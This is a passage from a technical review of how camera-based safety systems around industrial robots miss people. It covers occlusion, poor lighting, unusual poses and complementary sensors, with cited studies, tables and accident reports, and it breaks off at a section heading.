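where $TP$ counts occupied cubes that the camera system correctly reported, $FP$ free cubes that it reported as occupied, and $FN$ occupied cubes that it reported as free. $UF$ and $UO$ count the free and occupied cubes that it did not monitor. Leaving space unobserved therefore lowers the score, even if the system never reports anything false.

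Many camera positions around the walls had high $F_1$ scores, but those behind a second person who blocked the view of the operator scored much lower. Fewer positions scored well on Cohen's kappa, which also counts correctly identified free space. A camera that is good at showing where someone is can therefore be poor at confirming that a space is empty. Neither score alone measures safety. In $F_1$, missing a cube that contains a hidden hand counts the same as reporting a cube of empty air as occupied, so the setup with the best score may not be the one that hides the least of the person.

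Rozlivek and colleagues also tested combinations of a camera on the robot's base, a proximity-sensing cover on the arm and a pressure pad on the floor. In the space around the person, every combination that included the pad had almost the same $F_1$ score as all three sensors together. A pad doesn't need a line of sight, and the simulation treated all the space above it as occupied when someone stood on it. The pad still missed an arm that reached beyond its edge. All these results come from simulated scenes, most of them static, so they are more useful for comparing layouts than for predicting how often a real system would miss someone.

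Extra cameras also have to stay calibrated to each other, or one may mark the wrong part of the room as empty. Even a well-planned set leaves gaps. Clara Vu, a co-founder of Veo Robotics, explained in Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety* that a cell with a standard industrial arm always has some space that no sensor can observe, either temporarily or permanently. Her example was a person reaching into such a space right next to the robot.

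### Treating unseen space as occupied

The software can calculate which space is hidden from its sensors, but not what is in that space. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes an early NIST system that used laser scanners to measure the position and speed of anything moving near a robot, and signaled the robot when to stop and restart. *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues, 2012) describes a companion project that added a function to monitor blocked views. Shackleford and colleagues pointed out that a robot could shut down whenever something partly blocked any one sensor, but that this would greatly limit how much people could work with it.

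Veo Robotics developed the idea for whole cells in three dimensions. According to Intel, Veo's FreeMove system uses up to eight time-of-flight sensors around the cell. The system updates its picture 30 times a second (Denenberg, 2019, *3D sensors*). The company's patent, *Ensuring safe operation of industrial machinery* (Vu, Denenberg and colleagues, 2022), describes software that divides the cell into cubes, for example 5 centimetres wide, and follows each sensor's line of sight to the first surface it meets. The software marks cubes in front of that surface as empty, cubes at the surface as occupied, and cubes behind it as unknown. If a cube is unknown from every sensor's position, the system treats it as occupied when calculating whether the robot may move.

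Vu and colleagues' software marks a cube of space as empty only if the sensor detects something farther along the same line, such as the floor. The robot can use a space only after the system has seen that it is empty, whereas a controller that runs at full speed when its detector reports nobody treats unseen space as empty by default. The rule also helps with dark clothing, which may reflect too little infrared light for the sensor to register. An ordinary depth system could treat the missing signal as empty space. The software also keeps checking that the sensors' positions still match the fixed parts of the cell, and can stop the robot if they don't.

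Assuming that a person occupies any hidden region causes needless stops. In the pallet cell, the hidden region begins at the far edge of the stack. Whenever the arm placed a box there, the system would have to assume that a person was touching the gripper. With a single camera, the robot could never finish a pallet, so the engineers would have to add a sensor on the far side or stop monitoring the region. The patent lets users mark an area as safe if something else guards it, such as a cage, but someone could misuse that setting on an open area to end the stops.

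Vu and colleagues call the basic rule "overly conservative" in some cases and propose a refinement. Unknown space becomes "potentially occupied" only if it borders an entrance, a detected object or other potentially occupied space. The label then spreads through the unknown space at the pace of a moving person and stays until a sensor detects that the space is empty. If the arm blocks the view of an empty patch for half a second, a person moving at 1.6 m/s could have gone 0.8 metres into it, so the robot can keep using the part beyond that. The refinement does little for the space behind the pallet, because once someone could have entered it, the label remains until another sensor has a clear view. It also assumes that unknown space away from entrances was empty to begin with.

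The patent describes a design but gives no rates of missed people or needless stops. TÜV Rheinland, an outside assessor, did certify the product, FreeMove, under ISO 13849, according to Robotics 24/7's *Veo Robotics Obtains ISO Safety Certification for FreeMove*. In August 2024 the warehouse-automation company Symbotic (2024) announced that it had bought substantially all of Veo's assets. *Symbotic acquires Veo Robotics for $8.7M* (Crowe, 2024) gives the price as $8.7 million. Symbotic planned to build FreeMove into its own warehouse systems.

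*Performance Evaluation Methods for Human Detection and Tracking Systems for Robotic Applications* (Shneier, Hong and colleagues, 2015), published by NIST, gives figures for two kinds of error. A "false clear" area is one the system reports as free although a person is in it, and a "false occupied" area is one the robot would avoid for no reason. In the tests, people wearing hard hats with position sensors stood, walked and jogged in an area 5 metres square, sometimes among cardboard boxes. The researchers compared the participants' true positions with those from a human detector using an RGB-D camera. They argued that a robot's planner must treat hidden areas as if they contained a person, and included this rule in their scoring.

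For one moving person, the detection rate fell from 59% without boxes to 11% with them. False clear areas appeared in 2 of 20 such tests without boxes and in 12 of 19 with them. Across all conditions, Shneier and colleagues required zero false clear areas but report them in 97 of 169 tests, although the counts in their tables add up to 71. The average false occupied area for one walking person rose from 7% of the monitored floor to 31%. Part of that increase was floor behind the boxes, and part probably came from the detector's false alarms, which also rose sharply.

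The detector predates modern neural networks, so these miss rates are out of date, but the reason for the false clear areas is still relevant. In one test, a person walked directly in front of the sensor and the system never detected them. Marking hidden space as occupied cannot correct that error, because the space was in view. If the software calculates hidden regions from the people it has detected, missing a person can also cause it to treat the floor behind them as clear. Veo's method avoids this second error by calculating hidden space from every surface its sensors measure, whether or not the software recognises the surface as a person.

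## Poor lighting, glare and degraded images

A worker in full view of the camera can go undetected if the image has too little contrast between the worker and the background. Light from the worker reaches the lens, unlike in occlusion, but noise, blur or a patch of uniform white hides them in the image. The human detector and the vision-language judge both work from this same poor image, so image degradation is another source of the hard encounters in which joint misses concentrate.

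### Low light and motion blur

Each pixel of a camera converts light into electrons and counts them. The count varies randomly by about the square root of its average, and the camera's electronics add some noise of their own. Suppose a person's clothing reflects a fraction $C$ less light than the wall behind. The signal-to-noise ratio in one pixel is then

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{C\,N}{\sqrt{N + r^2}},$$

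where $N$ is the average number of electrons from the wall and $r$ is the electronic noise. With a contrast of 10%, electronic noise of 5 electrons and enough light for 10,000 electrons, the person differs from the wall by ten times the noise. With a hundredth of the light, the ratio falls to 0.9, so the difference is smaller than the random variation. Turning up the camera's gain brightens the image but amplifies the noise as well.

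Averaging over a hundred neighbouring pixels raises the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold. A torso covers thousands of pixels, so it is still detectable when the light is too dim to detect a hand, which is often the body part nearest the gripper.

Poor contrast mostly lowers the detector's confidence scores. In *Monitoring RAS operation*, a guide to camera-based separation monitoring from about 2021, Wang, Wang and colleagues discard any detection with a confidence below 80%. They accept that the network may miss someone in a single image, because it may detect them in the next. That works for brief disturbances, but in a dark cell the next image is just as dark. Their training data may not prepare the network for poor lighting either. They recommend simulated images partly because a simulator can vary the lighting, but they used theirs to produce images of the robot and took the images of people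 from a public photo collection.

A judge has no detection threshold and returns an answer for any image it receives. An answer of "allow" can mean that the floor is empty or that it is too dark to assess. A developer could add a third answer for unusable images, but would have to test whether the model returns that answer when it should.

A camera can collect more light by keeping its shutter open longer, but this blurs anything that moves during the exposure. In a thirtieth of a second, someone walking at 1.6 m/s moves 5 centimetres, more than half the width of a forearm. If a walking robot turns its head at 30 degrees per second, the whole scene shifts by one degree in that time, or 7 centimetres at a distance of 4 metres. Wang and colleagues advise fixing the robot's base firmly, because vibration blurs the images and makes their network less accurate.

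Blur obscures the thin parts of the body first, so the detector misses hands and forearms. The judge may also miss an object in someone's hand, which could be what makes the situation dangerous. If the judge receives one image per second and that image is blurred, it has to rely on it until the next one arrives, while a detector running at 30 frames per second has many more chances to get a sharp frame in that time.

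Adding light avoids this trade-off. *Active Illumination Control in Low-Light Environments using NightHawk* (2025) describes a robot that inspects dark culverts and adjusts its lamp and camera exposure together. This led to a 47% improvement in feature tracking, which follows distinctive points from one image to the next. Neither a constant lamp nor exposure control alone worked as well. The result concerns navigation, so the gain for detecting people could be quite different.

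### Glare, sudden changes and dirt

Too much light also destroys contrast. If a pixel can hold 10,000 electrons, a wall that would produce 15,000 and a person who would produce 12,000 both appear pure white, and no later processing can recover the difference. The detector has no outline to find there, and the judge may correctly identify a bright window but have no evidence of the person in front of it.

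Automatic exposure can hide people in dark areas. When a loading door opens onto a sunny yard, the camera shortens its exposure to suit the bright area, and a worker in the dark interior becomes hard to distinguish from image noise. If the camera then needs ten frames to adjust at 30 frames per second, a person walking covers half a metre before the image is usable again. A learned safety model that runs too slowly to process every frame may receive only a bad one, or miss the disturbance altogether.

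Dirt on the lens lowers contrast in part of the image or blocks that part completely. The dirt stays in the same place, so the detector can miss a person for as long as they remain in the affected part of the cell. The judge loses the same area and may fill it in with the expected floor. Condensation is harder to notice because it gradually softens the whole image.

### Depth cameras in darkness and sunlight

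Many depth cameras supply their own infrared light, so darkness affects them much less than it does a colour camera. A stereo camera compares two views and calculates distance from the shift between them. A structured-light camera projects a known pattern and measures how surfaces displace it. A time-of-flight camera measures how long its light takes to return.

| Type | In darkness | In strong sunlight |
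|---|---|---|
| Stereo without a projector | Fails, because neither view has detail to match | Works unless the images saturate |
| Stereo with an infrared projector | Works within the projector's range | Loses the projected pattern, but can match natural detail |
| Structured light | Works | Often fails, because sunlight drowns the pattern |
| Time of flight | Works | Range falls and noise rises |

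A depth camera may also return a distance that is wrong. For stereo, the error is roughly

$$\delta Z = \frac{Z^2}{f B}\,\delta d,$$

where $Z$ is the distance, $f$ the focal length in pixels, $B$ the spacing between the two lenses and $\delta d$ the matching error in pixels. With a focal length of 640 pixels and lenses 5 centimetres apart, a matching error of a tenth of a pixel gives an error of 5 centimetres at 4 metres. If poor contrast raises the matching error to half a pixel, the distance is off by 25 centimetres. An engineer who measured $Z_d$, the allowance for uncertainty in the person's position, in good light would then have made it too small.

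The RealSense D435i that Bricher and Müller used contains two infrared cameras, an infrared projector and a separate colour camera. In a dark cell, its depth image may still show a person-shaped surface when its colour image shows nothing. But their software looks up depth only for a person it has already found in the colour image, so the depth data would go unused. An occupancy monitor that worked directly on the depth image would avoid this.

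Depth and colour images from one camera unit are only partly independent because they share a viewpoint, a housing, a cable and often a clock. Having both images helps most in darkness, but a splash of oil can cover all the lenses at once, and a loose cable removes both.

### Pedestrian braking at night

Research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation that tests vehicles, found that the automatic pedestrian braking systems already used in cars reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads.

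Newer automatic emergency braking systems do better at night. In tests by AAA, the American motoring association, four recent cars travelling at 25 mph avoided a dummy crossing the road at night in 60% of runs (*Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation*, 2025), compared with none in a 2019 test that followed similar procedures. Performance still varies widely between vehicles. When IIHS (2026) tested cargo vans and heavy pickups, those rated poor or marginal failed to slow enough in most night trials with an adult dummy, while two electric delivery vans earned the top rating.

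*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) examined how street lighting and clothing affect automatic emergency braking in three 2023 cars. The dummy that crossed in front of each car wore black clothing, white clothing, a reflective jacket over black, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The table gives the average speed reduction with low beams for each combination, as reported in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

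| Car and street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The third car, a Subaru Forester, avoided the dummy in all but one of its 53 runs, so the task was possible with equipment already on sale. With high beams and no street lighting, the Honda's reduction for the dummy in black rose from 0% to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%.

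The reflective strips had the opposite effect to what road workers expect. At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% for a dummy in plain black but did not slow at all when the dummy wore the strips. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected the strips as separate segments instead of one human form, though they did not test this. They ran at most three trials per condition in each of two crossing scenarios, so the smaller differences between cells of the table mean little. It is harder to attribute to chance that two cars never responded to the dummy with strips at any lighting level.

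Real workwear has its strips on fluorescent fabric, and Kidd and Spivey did not establish whether that combination would help. AAA tested a full high-visibility outfit that had both. In daylight the cars avoided the dummy 95% of the time, but at night the outfit's effects ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection.

Two of Kidd and Spivey's three cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that did not respond to the reflective strips must have had radar. Radar works in the dark and does not depend on how clothing looks. One possible explanation is that the software brakes for a pedestrian only if the camera confirms one, so radar cannot make up for the camera's misses.

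The percentages do not transfer to a robot cell. Factories usually have several hundred lux of light, far more than the brightest condition in these tests, and a car has to detect a pedestrian from much farther away than a robot does. The tests also measured braking, so they counted both late and missed detections as failures. Conditions are more similar when a technician enters a cell that normally runs with the lights off, or when a household robot works at night.

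The clothing result may also matter in well-lit cells. Reflective strips send light back towards its source, so they look brightest to a camera when the light is beside the lens. A depth camera's infrared projector is even closer to its lens than a car's headlights are to the car's camera. A safety vest could therefore saturate part of the infrared image and leave a hole or a false distance in the depth data. Engineers should test this with the vests their own workers wear.

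### Thermal cameras and Safe-Night VLA

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects emit because of their temperature, so they need no external lighting. In *Safe-Night VLA*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added a thermal camera to a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm. They displayed temperature and depth as false-colour images and passed these, with the ordinary colour image, through the model's existing vision and language networks. They left those networks unchanged and retrained only the parts that turn the networks' output into movement.

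They trained four versions with different inputs and ran 50 trials of each task. In one task the robot had to pick a hot or cold bottle from two that looked identical, and in the other it had to dig up a warm chicken wing buried in cat litter. The table gives success rates with a safety filter that kept the arm away from modelled obstacles.

| Inputs | Bottle, normal light | Bottle, dim | Buried object, normal light | Buried object, dim |
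|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 42% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Colour and depth | 38% | 12% | 24% | 2% |
| Colour and thermal | 86% | 22% | 66% | 48% |
| All three | 82% | 64% | 78% | 72% |

In the version with colour and thermal images, Yu and colleagues dimmed only the colour image, in software, so the thermal image was unaffected. Success with the bottles still fell from 86% to 22%. The robot apparently relied on the colour image for the shape and position of objects, and the thermal image could not replace it. Depth made up for much of the loss. A safety layer with a second working sensor can therefore still fail if its network has learned to depend on the first.

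The colour-only result also gives some indication of how darkness affects a vision-language model. Success with colour alone fell to zero even though training included random changes in brightness. But the drop does not predict a judge's miss rate, because these tasks were hard to do from a colour image in any light, and a judge only has to detect a person. The room stayed lit, so darkness did not affect the depth camera in these tests.

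Yu and colleagues also placed a mirror in the scene, so that one box looked like two. In normal light and without the safety filter, the version with colour and thermal images chose correctly in 12 of 20 trials, compared with 2 for colour alone and 3 for colour and depth. The version with all three inputs chose correctly in only 4. A likely reason is that a depth camera also places the reflected object behind the mirror, so the depth data would have appeared to confirm the mistake in the colour image.

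Ordinary glass blocks the radiation that thermal cameras detect. This is why the mirror did not produce a second warm box, but it also prevents a thermal camera from detecting a worker behind a glass screen. Contrast also disappears when an object and its background emit about the same amount of radiation, which is called thermal crossover. This could nearly happen with a worker who is wearing insulating overalls on a hot day or standing in front of an oven.

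A thermal camera would still be a useful addition to a dark cell, because the conditions that degrade its images are mostly different from those that degrade a colour camera's. However, *Safe-Night VLA* did not test thermal imaging on people, and the paper's safety filter does not account for unmodelled moving obstacles, such as someone walking in. A judge that processed thermal images in the same way would also keep its original image encoder and any weaknesses that encoder has with unusual human shapes.

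### Faults that affect several sensors

Darkness and glare are functional insufficiencies, since the camera works as designed. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) groups them with broken parts in a single taxonomy for cameras, lidar and radar. Its five categories are hardware, environmental, calibration, software and synergistic faults. Synergistic faults arise when two causes interact, as when a cracked lens lets in moisture.

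Software for combining sensors often assumes that the sensors degrade independently. This is reasonable when the sun blinds a camera while a radar keeps measuring distance. It can fail when software faults corrupt or delay data before the data are combined, or when calibration faults put data in the wrong place while each sensor still appears healthy. Slow calibration drift is especially hard to notice because the system keeps running as the sensors gradually come to disagree. Rain, condensation and dirt on sensor covers affect cameras, radars and laser scanners. Dust and sunlight can also interfere with laser scanners.

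Possenti and colleagues also released software that adds 94 such faults to recorded data. To simulate a silent failure, it repeats a camera's last good image or outputs no lidar points. In a robot cell, either could look like an empty floor. Another fault delivers camera images up to 0.8 seconds late. At that delay, a walker is 1.3 metres from where the image shows them, and the two-metre separation distance in the earlier example would have to double. The researchers did not base the severity levels on measurements of real faulty sensors, and they did not measure how many people a detector would miss under each fault, so an engineer can use the software to find weaknesses but not to estimate a miss rate.

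### Stopping the robot when image quality falls

A robot can stop when an image is unusable, whether or not the software has detected a person in it. This check protects against misses by both layers because it doesn't depend on either one recognising the person. It doesn't help when the image is clear but the networks fail to recognise the person in it.

Possenti and colleagues recommend different checks for different faults. Software can catch frozen or late images by inspecting timestamps and frame order. It can also compare the pixels of successive images, which should differ slightly because of sensor noise even when nothing in the scene moves. For calibration, they suggest checking whether different sensors agree on where things are, and for dirt, weather and ageing parts, monitoring each sensor's condition.

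Average brightness is a poor measure of that condition because automatic exposure keeps the average steady as the room darkens, while noise and blur increase. The check should therefore also read the camera's exposure time and gain. It should also examine small regions of the image, because a dark corner large enough to hide a crouching worker may barely change the average.

In a fixed cell, engineers can paint markers on the floor and require the software to find them in every image. If the software can't find one, the cause could be poor light, dirt, lost focus or a knocked camera. The markers should have no more contrast than the least visible clothing worn in the cell, because black-and-white markers can still be detected in images too poor to show a worker in grey overalls against a grey floor. When a box or person covers a marker, the robot has to slow or stop unless another camera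 has a clear view of that spot.

Engineers can set the limits by dimming the lights in steps while people in different clothing walk through the cell with the robot switched off. The robot should stop at a light level well above the one where the detector begins to miss more people. Engineers should test each outfit at several light levels, because more light does not always help. The Honda slowed by 95% for the dummy in white at 10 lux, but by only 62% at 20 lux.

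## Unusual body poses and appearances

Detection software can miss a person even when the camera image is clear and well lit. Neural networks find people by their resemblance to the people in their training images. An upright pedestrian resembles thousands of them, but a worker curled up under a conveyor resembles very few. Better lighting sharpens the image of that worker but does not make his outline more like those in the training images.

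### What the training photographs leave out

The people in MS COCO, the photo collection used to train three of the four methods that Bricher and Müller tested, are mostly standing or walking. Jiang, Jin and colleagues (2022) sorted the collection's poses into 20 groups in *PoseTrans*. The largest group had more than 25,000 examples, while nearly half the groups had fewer than 2,000 each. Squatting was among the rare poses. A pose estimator trained in the usual way was less precise on the rare groups, but this doesn't show how often a detector would completely miss people in those poses.

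Most public datasets also contain only views from about chest height, and pose estimators fail on views from above and below, according to *PoseGen* (2023). *Panoramic Distortion-Aware Tokenization for Person Detection and Localization in Overhead Fisheye Images* (2025) explains that overhead fisheye images are scarce because someone has to attach a camera to a ceiling to take them. From directly above, a standing worker's head and shoulders are visible but the legs are almost entirely hidden, and crouching also hides the legs. This may matter a good deal, because in the street scenes of *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, hiding joints from the hips down raised miss rates by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 5 for hiding the eyes, ears and nose.

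Automatic labelling can make rare poses even rarer in a dataset. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, studied images for robots that work among crews on solar-construction sites. Their software finds people, estimates where their joints are and discards anyone whose joint positions are too uncertain. Kneeling, squatting and deeply bent workers made up only 2% of the 3,762 examples it kept. Such workers passed the filter at 26% to 66% of the rate of everyone else, according to four rough checks. The checks can mistake a half-hidden person for a crouching one, so the true figure is uncertain. They also cover only people the software had found.

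### How the threshold hides the loss

For example, a detector may give an upright worker a confidence score of 0.9 but a crouching one only 0.4, and the confidence threshold then discards the weaker detection. Engineers often choose the threshold that gives the best $F_1$ score on a set of labelled images, as Agarwal and colleagues did. $F_1$ weighs misses and false alarms equally and counts every person the same.

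Suppose the labelled images contain 1,000 people, 20 of them crouching. At a low threshold, the detector finds 932 of the upright people and 18 of the crouching ones, with 60 false alarms, for an $F_1$ of 0.945. At a higher threshold, it finds the same 932 upright people but only 3 of the crouching ones, with 30 false alarms. $F_1$ rises to 0.952, so an engineer would pick the higher threshold.

Published accuracy figures rarely expose this. *ADG-Pose* (2022) points out that results on the standard datasets mostly emphasise precision and often ignore recall.

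### A hand without a body

The usual COCO skeleton has 17 points, including one for each shoulder, elbow, wrist, hip, knee and ankle, but none for the fingers. A technician who reaches into the cell from behind a panel may therefore show the camera only two of these points, the wrist and elbow, or just the wrist if the elbow is out of view.

How well a pose estimator handles a person with few visible joints depends on whether it looks for people or joints first. A top-down method draws a box around each person and then looks for joints inside it. In *KoARob*, a project on AI-based safety for robot cells, Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif warn that such methods are more likely to miss the whole person when very few joints are visible, because the first stage produces no box. A bottom-up method looks for joints first and then assembles them into people. It can find a lone wrist, but the software may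 then discard it as too little to count as a person.

When a worker bends into a machine, the camera captures only the hips and legs. The software may well still detect a person, but speed and separation monitoring (SSM) then measures the distance to the worker's hips, even though the head and arms are inside the machine, where the danger is.

### Measured losses in low poses

Agarwal and colleagues isolated the effect of pose by rendering 200 construction scenes several times, keeping the cameras, lighting and positions fixed and changing only the people. Their detector was a YOLO11s network trained on COCO and then on 200 construction photographs. It found 54.6% of the 968 figures when they stood upright, and about 37% when the same figures were given poses from real images. The table shows how recall changed in each comparison.

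| Change to the figures | Change in recall, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Different human models, both standing | +17 |
| Standing to real poses, all 968 people | −17 |
| Standing to real poses, 130 people clear of others and of the image edge | −29 |
| Same 130, with standing figures shrunk to the height of the posed ones | −18 |
| Same 130, with posed figures enlarged to the height of the standing ones | −25 |

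A crouching person is shorter in the image, and people who look small in an image are harder to detect, but the last two rows show that height explains only part of the loss. The rest comes from the changed outline or from limbs that hide other parts of the body.

Absolute recall is low because the detector had never been trained on rendered images, so these results don't imply that a real system would miss 63% of crouching workers. The differences in recall between conditions are more informative. Surprisingly, the first row shows that replacing one set of computer-generated people with another, with everyone still standing, changed recall as much as the poses did.

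### Suits, loads and wheelchairs

That sensitivity to appearance means detectors may also miss people whose outline or surface looks unusual. A hooded protective suit hides the face, hair and neck, and a large carton may hide all but the legs of the worker carrying it. Reflective clothing also changes how a person looks, and it kept two of the cars in the night tests from braking. There seem to be few measurements of how often detectors miss people in protective suits or people climbing on machinery.

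Pose estimation errors for wheelchair users are better documented. In *WheelPose*, Huang, Pei and colleagues (2024) show a standard pose estimator placing a user's shin on the wheel of the chair, placing legs on the upper body, and failing to detect a wheelchair dancer at all. They attribute the errors to training data and cite a survey of 704 open datasets of human movement, which found none that included disabled people playing sports, making art or doing everyday tasks. Robots in homes and hospitals will routinely encounter wheelchair users, though a robot in a factory cell may never do so.

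### Whether a judge misses different people

Vision-language models learn from a much wider range of images than COCO, so a judge might recognise people whom a detector misses. Research on falls gives some support for this. In *From zero-target transfer to target-site personalization* (2026), an InternVL model with no special training scored 0.939 at separating clips of falls from other clips, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A system built on a YOLO pose estimator scored 0.802, even though its final stage had been trained on falls. Another vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, did little better than the pose system, at 0.821. These are overall scores, so we cannot tell from them whether the models failed on the same clips.

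When vision-language models fail such tests, they have often detected the person but misjudged what the person is doing. *OmniFall* (2025) found that two models with 8 billion parameters labelled nearly everyone who had fallen as merely "lying". That label would be enough for a robot that only has to keep its distance, but the mistake would matter if it led the judge to classify a collapsed worker as resting and not intervene.

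*Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026) tested a model on thermal video of 32 by 24 pixels. The model recognised 77% of falls when the person was still on the floor at the end of the clip and 62% when they had already got up. In some of the misses, its output described the person as crouching, kneeling or sitting down. In 34 others, its output placed the person out of view below the frame, which the prompt excluded as a fall. In 28 of those 34, the model's explanation described a collapse, so it had detected the event but gave the wrong answer because of a line in the prompt.

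These errors differ from those of a detector that reports nobody, which is an argument for asking a judge only whether anyone is there. But low poses remain difficult even for a broadly trained detector. Agarwal and colleagues ran their rendered scenes through OWLv2, an open-set detector that they had not trained on construction images. When the figures changed pose, its recall fell by 15 points, compared with 17 for the YOLO network. With height matched, OWLv2's recall fell by 10 points. In the smaller group of 130 people, the drop was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They report the two detectors' losses separately and did not count how many people both missed.

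No published study appears to have run a vision-language judge and a person detector on the same images of crouching, lying or partly visible workers and counted the workers that both missed. Until one does, the OWLv2 result is a reason to expect at least some overlap in their misses.

### Rare poses close to the machine

Low poses are rare in photographs but common where robots are most dangerous. People kneel to free a jammed box, crawl under an arm to inspect it, and lean into the frame to reach a sensor. Someone who trips may land on the floor within reach of the gripper. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) presents a dataset for detecting people around farm machinery. It puts falling and lying people in a separate group because they may be unable to move out of the way.

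An average miss rate from ordinary footage can therefore be badly wrong for a maintenance visit. Suppose a judge and a detector each miss 2% of upright people and 20% of people in low poses, and fail independently within each group. If 2% of encounters involve low poses, each layer misses the person in 2.4% of encounters, and both miss the same person in 0.12%. If the robot jams and half of encounters involve low poses, those rates rise to 11% for each layer, almost five times as high, and 2% for both together, about seventeen times as high.

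In September 2026, a worker in Goseong, South Korea, went under a palletising robot to inspect it. A colleague who came out first assumed that he had left too and restarted the machine, and the arm crushed the worker against the floor, according to Seoul Shinmun's *[속보] 로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져… 식품 제조공장서 점검 중 사고* (2026). He died four days later. 최 (2026), in *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황*, reported that the labour ministry found nobody had carried out lockout, which means locking the power off while someone is inside. The case shows how someone can be in the most dangerous part of a cell when the robot restarts without anyone else realising, though it is not evidence about cameras because it was a person who missed him.

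### The 2023 death in South Korea

Earlier, in November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in the same county killed a man whose employer had sent him to check the machine. The death became known around the world as a case of mistaken identity. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023), citing the Yonhap news agency, reported that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from the boxes of peppers it was stacking.

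Police rejected that account the next day. An anonymous police official said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box", according to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023). The robot's sensors were designed to identify boxes, and security video indicated that the man had approached the robot holding a box, which probably triggered the arm. The head of the investigation described the robot as a simple machine without advanced AI. Kim's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, written for the Associated Press, adds that early evidence pointed more to human error than to a machine fault, though police were still examining both.

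The arm seized the man and pressed him against a conveyor, and he died of head and chest injuries. The explanation involving the box he carried is preliminary and comes from an unnamed official. No later official finding or court ruling appears to be public. Nothing in the police account suggests that the robot had a human detector that could have failed.

If the police explanation is right, the sensor correctly detected a box but had no way to report the man holding it. A similar accident at an Australian fertiliser factory involved no recognition. WorkSafe WA's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013) describes a worker who entered the fenced area while the robot still had power and accidentally activated a light sensor, which caused a palletiser's arm to move and trap him against the rollers of the pickup station. In both plants the sensor started a movement, so a person who triggered it was in more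 danger than one it missed.

### Training on rare cases

The most direct remedy is to train on the missing poses. *Real-Time Video Anomaly Detection Using YOLO Pose Estimation and CLIP-Based Semantic Scoring* (2026) reports that a small fine-tuned detector found 98% of people in normal poses and 96% of those in abnormal ones, such as lying or sitting on the floor. It still missed people in abnormal poses twice as often, but the gap is far smaller than in the construction renders. The test images came from the same indoor dataset as the training images, so the detector could perform worse in a robot cell.

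Real examples are slow to collect, and asking people to fall near machinery is dangerous. Huang and colleagues instead generated 70,000 images of wheelchair users from recorded and computer-generated movements, and fine-tuning on these images improved both detection and pose estimation. However, their figures all have four limbs, so the images do not cover amputees. Jiang and colleagues made new poses by rotating the limbs of photographed people by up to 35 degrees and discarding results that looked implausible. This adds variety, but it can hardly turn a standing pose into a crouch, and the filter may reject some unusual poses that real workers adopt.

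As an easier change, Agarwal and colleagues propose keeping a person in the detector's training set whenever the box around them is valid, even if the software cannot locate their joints. They have not yet tested whether this improves detection.

### Lower thresholds and reacting to anything

With a lower threshold, the detector finds people who scored just below the old one, but the robot also makes more needless stops. The change does not help with a worker who scores no higher than a stack of cartons. An engineer could limit the needless stops by using a low threshold only near the robot, where a miss matters most.

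Using several different networks can also make detection more sensitive if the robot responds to any of them. Bermuth and colleagues combined three pose estimators that watched a parcel-handling cell through five cameras. Individually, the three found 99.3%, 99.6% and 100% of people. When the software accepted every position that any of them proposed, it located every joint to within 30 centimetres, but 12% of the joints it marked were more than half a metre from a real one. A rule that the robot must stop whenever the three disagreed would have halted it in 21% of images.

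Bermuth and colleagues describe the combined system as 100% reliable over their short test, which used 1,100 labelled images of ten people doing one job, unpacking parcels at a table. Even if every image had been an independent trial, a perfect result would be compatible with a miss rate of almost 0.3%. The images were not independent, because many were taken a tenth of a second apart. The test also gives little evidence about whether the system would detect someone lying under the table.

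A safety layer that reacts to any object does not depend on a person looking familiar. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, a prototype for robot cells, adds conventional motion detection to its neural network to catch people who are hidden or look unfamiliar, including those in protective gear. Motion detection can lose a person who is not moving, such as a technician holding still over a bolt or an unconscious worker. If the software keeps updating its picture of the empty cell, it may gradually treat a motionless person as part of the background.

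A monitor that checks a depth image for occupied space does not rely on movement, but it usually ignores small objects to avoid stopping the robot for litter. A person lying flat may rise only 25 centimetres above the floor, so a rule that ignores anything lower than 30 centimetres would miss someone who had collapsed. Engineers can test for this before setting the limit by placing a mannequin face down on the floor, dressed in the clothes their workers wear.

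## What laser scanners, light curtains and other separate sensors add

A safety laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction and stops the robot when a surface appears inside a zone that should be empty. It doesn't have to recognize a person, so a worker kneeling over a jam, a worker in a hooded suit and a dropped carton all stop the robot. An unusual pose, which can lower a neural network's confidence, doesn't change how long the scanner's light takes to return. Scanners and similar sensors also miss people, mainly for geometric reasons, and they reduce the joint miss rate only if they detect some of the people the cameras miss.

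### From light pulse to stopped robot

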